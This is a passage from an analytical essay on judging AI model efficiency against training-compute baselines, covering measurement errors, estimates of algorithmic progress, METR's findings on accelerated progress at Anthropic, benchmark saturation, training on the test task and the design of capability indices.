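|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Nearly all published training-compute figures leave out other R&D compute, so the omission largely cancels when models are compared. It does not cancel fully because the omitted share differs between companies. Counting all R&D compute would move OpenAI's models right by a factor of 10.4 and MiniMax's by only 4.4, which would make MiniMax look 2.4 times more efficient relative to OpenAI than it does now. A company that follows others can skip experiments they have already done, so a lower factor would not be surprising.

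I wouldn't put much weight on this difference. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. There is also no obvious way to divide a year of experiments among the models they benefited. For most baselines it is better to leave experiments out and say so, but they belong in an estimate of what it costs to develop a model from scratch.

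### What errors in the compute figures do to the line

The figures are often rough even when everyone agrees on what to count. Developers of several of the largest models have disclosed too little for Epoch AI to estimate the training compute directly. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the cost of one MiniMax video model runs from $5 million to $51 million, a factor of 10. If such errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic axis, their standard deviation is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.

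An error in the compute estimate for the model being judged causes an equally large error in its multiplier. If the model's true compute is twice the estimate, its multiplier is twice as large as it should be. Models with underestimated compute are therefore more likely to stand out as efficient.

Errors in the other models' compute distort the line itself. Random errors spread the points sideways without changing their scores. Some of the points furthest to the right are there only because someone overestimated their compute, and their scores are too low for that position. The opposite happens on the left, so the fitted line is too flat:

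fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of true compute, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to true compute or capability.

The effect of the error depends on how widely the models' compute varies. The table applies an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude to two samples. In the wider sample, true compute has a standard deviation of 1.0 order of magnitude, so the factor is 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92. The other sample contains only frontier models. Its standard deviation is 0.4, so the factor is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64. The last column gives the multiplier for a model that scores 60% where the line predicts 50%.

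| Sample | Factor | Fitted slope if the true slope is 0.8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Wide sample | 0.92 | 0.73 | 3.6 |
| Frontier models only | 0.64 | 0.51 | 6.2 |

In the frontier-only sample, the errors nearly double the multiplier. They also make the largest models look better than they are, because a line that is too flat is too low at its right-hand end. An ordinary model with 6.3 times the sample's average compute, whose own compute figure is correct, would have a multiplier of 2.8 against the flattened line.

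Restricting a baseline to frontier models makes the models in it more alike, but it also makes errors in their compute figures more damaging. If those figures are less accurate for larger models, that could explain some of the difference Mertens and colleagues found between the slopes for smaller and larger models.

If the size of the errors were known, an analyst could divide the fitted slope by the flattening factor to recover the true slope. For models with undisclosed compute, the size of the errors is also a guess. Some errors may not be random. If the compute figures for the largest models omit the largest share, those models' points move left by more than the others and the line becomes too steep. A curve shared across labs can also be too steep because the labs with the most compute tend to have the best methods. These biases work against the flattening, but there is no reason to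 expect them to cancel it.

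## How fast does the baseline rise with time?

The training compute needed for a given capability falls from year to year as methods and data improve. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, even when much of it comes from data. The faster this progress is, the further an ordinary new model will be above an old curve.

### The error from an old curve

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that is ordinary for its date will have a compute multiplier of gᵗ when measured against a curve that is t years old. The table shows the effect for three values of g, each with some support in the research below. The last column assumes a slope of b = 0.8.

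| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Multiplier against a 6-month-old curve | Multiplier against an 18-month-old curve | Actual score where the 18-month-old curve predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 1.7 | 5.2 | 64% |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 3.2 | 32 | 77% |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7.7 | 465 | 89% |

Dividing the model's multiplier by gᵗ corrects for the curve's age. Suppose a new model has a multiplier of 20 against an 18-month-old curve. If g is 3 per year, the corrected multiplier is 3.8, which would still be impressive. If g is 10, it is 0.63, so the model is slightly worse than an ordinary one of its date. If g is 60, it is 0.04, and the developer wasted most of its compute. How good the model looks therefore depends on g, which nobody knows precisely.

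### Catching up and moving ahead

People disagree about g partly because they use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is how much more the leading labs can do with a given amount of compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because measuring it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well older methods would have performed with today's compute. Labs rarely use that much compute on old methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

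Catch-up can also be faster because a follower knows the capability is achievable, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI points out that this kind of training, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't help the largest model get further with the same compute. It is therefore better to correct for time using a catch-up rate if the model comes from a follower and a frontier rate if it comes from a leader.

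### Estimates from a formula

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper that Ho co-wrote. It covers 103 transformers and 127 language models of older kinds, all released between 2012 and 2023. The researchers fitted a scaling law in which efficiency improves exponentially with time, and found that the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year, or roughly 22,000 over the whole period. With updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

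A figure of 3 times a year is probably too low for a benchmark baseline in 2026. The paper uses data only up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning training and other post-training.

Ho and colleagues later used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is capability, F is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb, a model can reach the same capability with ln(F) lower by Δb/k, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

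For k, they used the average slope of the three generations of Llama models, 0.168. They found that b for the most capable models at each date rose by 0.297 a year. That gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

The result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies k.

| Source of the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
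| First Llama models | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. Growth in compute explains less of the yearly improvement, so more of that improvement is attributed to b, and each unit of b is worth more compute because the curve is flatter. Ho and colleagues are most suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range is 1 to 50 times a year, based on slopes from only twelve models.

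They left out models they knew were distilled, which brings the result closer to frontier progress. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 per year.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different measure of capability, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI lists their estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. Whitfill et al. also assume that spending on compute leads to better methods. In that case, g would fall if compute growth slowed.

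### Following the cheapest model

An analyst can measure the catch-up rate without a formula for capability, using what Epoch AI calls the "lines on a graph" approach. The analyst picks a score, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the minimum compute falls.

Aaron Scher did this in December 2025 for models released since 2023. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each index score of 5, 10, 15 and so on. The table shows some of the lines.

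| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period covered | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | about 30,000 times |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2 times |

The median of all the lines was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted more was 57×, usually rounded to 60×. He also considered other research, and his best guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

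As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6·10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8·10²³ FLOP and did better on the benchmarks. That is an 11-fold fall in training compute, equivalent to about 47-fold per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and produced about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

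The line for a score of 45 shows how the method can go wrong. It starts with Grok-3, which was trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what appears to be far less, because Anthropic was already more efficient, not because of a week's progress. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a rate of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

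One critic argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving Scher's results. Compute figures for leading models are often secret, so an inefficient model with a known figure can become the starting point of a trend line. A more efficient model may have reached the same score earlier, but it can't be plotted without a compute figure. The critic expected that removing the two models would lower the estimate to about the level found in earlier research.

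Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, though the average still fell a lot for an analysis that dropped only two models. The median is the safer summary because a few extreme lines have little effect on it.

Other objections still applied after the rerun. Later models are more likely to be trained towards the benchmarks, and test questions leak over time. Both would make compute requirements appear to fall faster than they do. The critic also saw the huge spread between lines as a sign the method is unreliable. Scher agreed that the exact number is uncertain but noted that nearly all the lines were steeper than 3 times a year. The critic also thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

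Scher and the critic then each made a forecast that could be checked. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8·10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would have used about 1.9·10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The critic forecast 3·10²³, a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6·10²² to 10²⁴. By then, the two disagreed by less than a factor of two. The forecast date has passed, but no one appears to have published the outcome.

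### How much uncertainty remains

In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed all these estimates and gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the individual estimates, this guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Epoch AI says the evidence is poor and the guess is liable to change.

One reason for caution, raised by Parker Whitfill, is that the 2024 paper falsely assumed that all labs are equally efficient at any given time. If efficiency is related to compute, the fit misestimates the effect of compute, and therefore the effect of time. For example, if small models get into a dataset only when they are unusually good, the fit underestimates the effect of compute and attributes too much of the improvement to time. If the richest labs also have the best methods, the error goes the other way. Epoch AI accepts that, because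 of this bias, the true rate could be much faster or slower than the paper's estimate, perhaps as much as nine times slower.

Ho and colleagues' later method is less exposed to this problem because it estimates the effect of compute within model families, but it relies on very few models. The regression by Mertens and colleagues provides another check because it gives each developer its own level of efficiency. Its 7.5-fold improvement on MMLU-Pro took between one and a half and two years, or roughly 3 to 4 times a year. This rate is for typical models on one benchmark, so the models that need the least compute could still have improved faster.

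A rate of 10 times a year also seems doubtful over a long period. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar, and thinks better data explains much of the improvement. Progress may also have sped up recently.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, seven years later, at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, suggests that this fall might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from better use of the chips, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two would reduce the FLOP count, by 40 times in total, or about 1.7 times a year. The breakdown is a guess, but it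 shows why a fall in cost shouldn't be used directly to update a compute baseline.

Epoch AI's interval, 2 to 50 times a year, is wide enough to make old curves almost useless. Against an 18-month-old curve, an ordinary model's multiplier could be anywhere from 2.8 to 354. Against a six-month-old curve, the range is only 1.4 to 7.1. Refitting the curve to recent models is therefore much better than correcting an old one, if enough recent models have known compute.

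### When better methods steepen the curve

So far, g has been the same for models of every size. But when a method makes the curve steeper, as the transformer did relative to the LSTM, a single yearly factor can't be right for both small and large models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by training small models with older and newer methods. Most of the changes, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each gave less than a twofold gain. Their effects also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold improvement, less than the 21.7-fold that multiplying their separate gains would predict.

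The move from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently. The revised paper puts the transformer's advantage at 7.9-fold for one level of loss and 29-fold for a lower one. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, the researchers fitted a power law to each design:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in C.

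Efficiency measured against an older architecture can rise even when algorithms haven't improved. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except increasing the amount of compute. Their models would become more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but not relative to the first transformers. In a similar example from the paper, the measured efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

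The researchers extended their curves to 1.3·10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the move to transformers, 3.7 from better balancing of model size and data, and about 2.6 from the remaining improvements. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20 times.

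Over eleven years, these totals work out to 2.1 times a year for the larger models and 1.3 times a year for the smaller ones. An 18-month-old curve would therefore be wrong by a factor of 3 for the larger models and 1.5 for the smaller ones.

The extrapolation is very long, though, because the largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, can move the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The experiments are good evidence that a method's advantage can grow with scale, but they only weakly constrain how large it is in a large model.

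They also stop at methods from 2023 and don't test better data or reasoning training. There is little public evidence on whether the latest improvements steepen the curve, which is the more useful question for present-day models. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test this, and they assumed that progress was the same at every scale.

### Ahead of its date or ahead of its compute

A model can be above the trend of capability against release date and exactly on the trend of capability against training compute, or the reverse. News reports often describe a new model as "above trend" without specifying which trend.

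Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year on their scale, or about 13 points on the public index. Better methods contributed about 7 of those points and more compute about 6. At their average slope, ten times the compute adds about 9 points.

If a lab uses ordinary methods for its date but ten times as much compute as the other leading labs, its model will be 9 points above the trend in time, or about eight months ahead of it. On a plot against compute, the same model matches the baseline, with a multiplier of 1.

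Suppose a smaller lab uses the same methods with a hundredth of the leaders' compute. Its model is 18 points, or about 16 months, behind theirs. Measured against an up-to-date compute baseline, its multiplier is again 1. Measured against an 18-month-old curve, its multiplier is about 15, assuming progress of 6 times a year. A commentator using the old curve could mistake 18 months of general progress for astonishing efficiency in this model.

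A break in the trend over time therefore doesn't show that anyone's methods improved faster. Showing that also requires knowing how compute changed.

### Do some labs improve faster than others?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some of this information at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9.

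This finding is about the trend over time. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also reviewed internal data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain the change. If that is right, Anthropic's compute baseline must have started to rise faster too.

A small change in the capability trend can imply a very large change in the yearly factor, g. For example, Ho and colleagues' trend has 0.30 a year from better methods and 0.25 from compute. If total progress rises 1.9-fold and the contribution from compute stays the same, the part from better methods rises to about 0.79. With k = 0.168, g then rises from 6 to about 110, and a curve only six months old would give an ordinary new model a multiplier of about 10. If total progress rises 1.4-fold instead, g is about 22.

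These estimates don't cover Anthropic, whose earlier pace and slope may have been different. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check the size of the change or the claim about compute.

METR got the figure of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says the number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

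The shape of the change is also in dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A baseline needs only a single correction for a jump, but a growing one for a steeper slope.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with research, though it thinks other factors influenced the change in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests a more familiar cause for that change, which is that large-scale reasoning training may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't speed up similarly until late 2025.

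The earlier change also appears in other data. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast, though their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on other measures from around the time reasoning models appeared, but no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code. So even at the same lab, the baseline may rise quickly for one kind of task and steadily for another.

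On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI and Anthropic each about doubled their rate of improvement, a year or more apart. For much of 2025, OpenAI was improving faster relative to its own past than Anthropic was, and Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI. An industry-wide baseline with one yearly factor would make each lab look exceptional just after its speed-up, even if the other lab was about to make the same improvement. Without OpenAI's compute figures, an outsider can't tell how much of its earlier speed-up came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

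## Why does the expected score depend on the task?

A tenfold increase in training compute adds more points on some tests than on others. Epoch AI plotted models' scores against training compute for two tests. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase above 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, it rose by about 17 points, but scores varied much more among models with similar compute. The plots include models up to early 2025 and leave out many of the strongest, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

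Guessing explains most of the difference between the slopes. A GPQA question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, which leaves only 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. Correcting for this raises the GPQA slope from 12 points to 16, almost the same as the slope on MATH, which isn't multiple choice.

The wider scatter on MATH reflects a real difference between the tests. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-70B used almost the same training compute, 7.8·10²⁴ and 7.9·10²⁴ FLOP, but scored 58% and 39% on MATH Level 5. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 19-point gap is equivalent to 13 times as much compute.

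A model can look more efficient on one test than on another. Meta released Llama 3-70B in April 2024 and Llama 3.1-70B three months later, and Epoch AI gives the same compute figure for both. The newer model scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. By Epoch AI's slopes for score against compute, gains of that size would normally take 3.8 times as much compute on GPQA Diamond and 10 times as much on MATH Level 5.

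Those slopes also mix the effect of compute with differences between developers. Llama 3.1-405B used 4.8 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-70B and scored 6 points higher on each test, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that slope, the 17-point gain on MATH would correspond to roughly 80 times as much compute, rather than 10 times. Two models are too few to determine which slope is right.

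Model size barely predicts the score on some tasks, so those tasks have almost no baseline. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* fitted S-shaped curves between model size and score on 19 of the tasks that make up BBH. Size accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on Ruin Names, in which a model picks the funniest small change to a famous name, but 12% on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

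### Floors and ceilings

Large differences in capability hardly change scores that are near chance or near perfect. Llama 2-70B, DeepSeek LLM 67B and Llama 3-8B were each trained with about 7 to 8·10²³ FLOP, and they scored 25%, 21% and 30% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Mistral 7B scored 14%. Epoch AI attributes scores below chance to models failing to understand the question format, so scores in this range partly measure whether a model can follow the format.

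Scores on other tasks are already at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. No later model can score higher on ExploitBench, however well its developer uses compute. Ho and colleagues add that errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below 100%.

The steeper the slope, the narrower the test's useful range. With b = 0.8, an ordinary model needs about 310,000 times as much compute to raise its score from 10% to 90%. With b = 1.6, it needs only about 560 times as much. The steeper test separates similar models better within its useful range, but Epoch AI notes that such tests are likely to saturate quickly. Epoch AI also finds that developers have usually exhausted a benchmark within one to three years.

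### When smooth progress looks sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extending a curve through the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. If abilities often emerged this way, the first model past the threshold would score far above any baseline.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden improvements can come from the scoring method. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found sharp jumps with all-or-nothing measures such as exact match, but smooth curves when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

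*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains the effect by treating a task as a chain of steps. If a task has r steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right with probability q, the model succeeds with probability qʳ. The table shows an invented case in which each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

| Training compute | One step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
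|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

Scores on the 50-step task barely seem to change until 10²⁴ FLOP, then rise sharply. The same models are already approaching the maximum score on single steps. The first developer to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP might appear to have made a breakthrough on long tasks, although its model is exactly on the trend for single steps. Giving partial credit would show the progress that exact-match scoring hides.

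Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Krajewski and colleagues contrast Schaeffer's account with later work by Du and colleagues, who linked some jumps to particular levels of pre-training loss. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a real threshold in a purpose-built retrieval problem, which a transformer can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers.

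The jump on MMLU also remains under smoother scoring, and a third explanation fits it better. Older models may have known many of the answers but lacked practice with this kind of test.

### Practice on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe practices that prepare a model for benchmarks during pre-training, such as adding instructions and example answers to the training text or choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

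To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the score from guessing. Models score at chance until log C reaches cₑ, and then accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

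Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with pre-training, but it eliminated the newer models' advantage. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of practice.

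To test this explanation, the researchers recreated the advantage by fine-tuning one copy of each older model on the practice material. These copies scored 9 points higher than the other copies on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, close to the difference between newer and older models. After both sets of copies were trained further on practice material, the gap fell below one point.

A model can practise the test task in this way without seeing any of the test's questions, whereas leaked questions let it memorise particular answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by changing the format of the questions. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation. In the multiple-choice format, it sees all the options and picks one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.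 HellaSwag is a test of common sense.

| Test | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps below 2 points is statistically significant. If the newer models had memorised answers, they should have done better in both formats, but they were mostly better at multiple choice, and didn't necessarily know more. Replacing the questions would deal with leaked answers, but it wouldn't remove this advantage if the new questions were also multiple choice.

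Extra practice greatly changes a compute baseline. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 for their compute, and an older family, Pythia, scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three followed similar curves. On MMLU, 64,000 practice examples also lowered the compute at which the older models began to beat guessing from 1.3·10²² FLOP to 5.6·10²⁰, about a twenty-third as much. Compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

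The mathematics result is harder to interpret because hundreds of thousands of examples teach a model how to solve problems as well as how to present an answer. A developer that included such material in pre-training has a model that can solve more problems, and the unadjusted score measures that ability. Comparing models after equal practice shows whose pre-training provides the better starting point. The experiment covers models only up to 2024, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results for 36 instruction and chat models.

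Outsiders often can't adjust for practice because they can't fine-tune closed models, but the adjustment has become easier for open models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the practice material with one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. After this preparation, models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, agreed much better than before.

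A developer can also choose pre-training data to raise a model's score on a particular test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scored web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the closest matches. This improved results about as much as doubling the training compute would, but selecting for one benchmark often lowered scores on others. A model trained this way could score above the baseline on the chosen test and below it on others.

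Even without any special training, the format of the questions changes how well compute predicts the result, so two analysts can get different baselines from the same questions. Held, Hall and colleagues tried three formats for the MMLU questions in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). With the usual lettered options, scale accounted for only 28% of the variation in loss, and the best accuracy was 82%. With a cloze-like format, the figures were 68% and 58%. With a hybrid, which lists the options but scores the full text of each answer, they were 61% and 81%. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), that seemingly harmless changes in the set-up can completely change a trend.

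### Subjects that improve at different rates

Differences between tasks remain when one team trains all the models and controls the compute. Held and colleagues trained 255 small models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three collections of text. They then asked whether the gap between two subjects grows or shrinks with compute:

loss on one subject / loss on a reference subject = γ × C^Δ

γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δ is negative, the weaker subject catches up.

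On MMLU, the weaker subjects caught up as training compute increased, though how closely depended on the training text. With the Nemotron-CC collection, the loss on science and technology questions fell from 2.45 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.56 at 10²⁰, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduced the loss by about 20% in science and technology and 29% in the humanities. With another collection, DCLM, the humanities loss was still 12% higher than the science and technology loss at 10²⁰ FLOP.

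So a small model that is weak in the humanities may be normal for its compute and data, while the same weakness would be unusual in a larger model. But these rates can't hold as compute keeps growing. Extending the Nemotron-CC rates to 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss on humanities questions about 40% lower than on science and technology questions, which is hard to believe.

Other gaps widened as compute increased. The models got better at predicting every regional variety of English, but Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English, while Canadian English caught up slightly. The gaps changed when Held and colleagues made the models larger, but hardly at all when they only added training tokens. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that how compute is split between model size and training data matters, as well as the total.

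### What developers specialise in

Developers also choose what their models should be good at, and Epoch AI's subject indices show the effect. *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well in other subjects.

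In most generations, Anthropic's Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general index predicts, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). They have done worse at mathematics, but that gap may be closing. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within a point of the general one.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives these ratings as of 16 September 2026:

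| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Suppose Astra's general index is exactly what its training compute predicts, and ten times the compute adds about 9 points on every index. Its multiplier is then 1 on the general index, 2.8 in mathematics and 0.6 in software engineering, so whether the model is above, on or below the baseline depends on the tests. Many of these ratings are uncertain by a few points or more, so the long-running pattern in Claude models is better evidence of specialisation than Astra's figures from a single day.

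Epoch AI scales the subject indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Readers can therefore use them to compare models with one another, but not to tell whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software.

### One index or several tests?

Whether one broad index is enough depends partly on why models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Models that scored high on a second, much weaker dimension did relatively well on tests of working independently on a computer and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second dimension were all Claude models.

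The essay offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving that ability makes a model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that world, each task needs its own baseline, because how far a model exceeds it depends on which abilities its developer invested in.

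The best practical argument for an index is that it remains useful after models reach the maximum score on individual tests. Training for one test also changes the index less than it changes that test's score. Scores on different benchmarks largely agree, as the correlations behind the Epoch index show. Some of that agreement is trivial because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlations could be weaker among current models.

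An index still depends on which tests go into it and how its makers combine them. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) excluded three of eleven candidate benchmarks. One of them, COPA, has only 100 questions and would have contributed about two thirds of the variance in a nine-test average. The number of main dimensions also depends on how the scores are scaled. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, one dimension accounted for 72% of the shared variation in raw BBH scores, but after the scores were converted to log-odds, two dimensions accounted for about 40% each.

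*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that equal steps on the Epoch index needn't be equal steps in ability, because the spacing comes from modelling assumptions. This is a serious problem for claims about how much more capable one model is than another, but a less serious one for a compute multiplier, which compares the compute that two models need to reach the same rating. Stretching part of the scale would move the ratings and the baseline together, so the multiplier wouldn't change if the analyst refitted the curve without forcing it to be straight.

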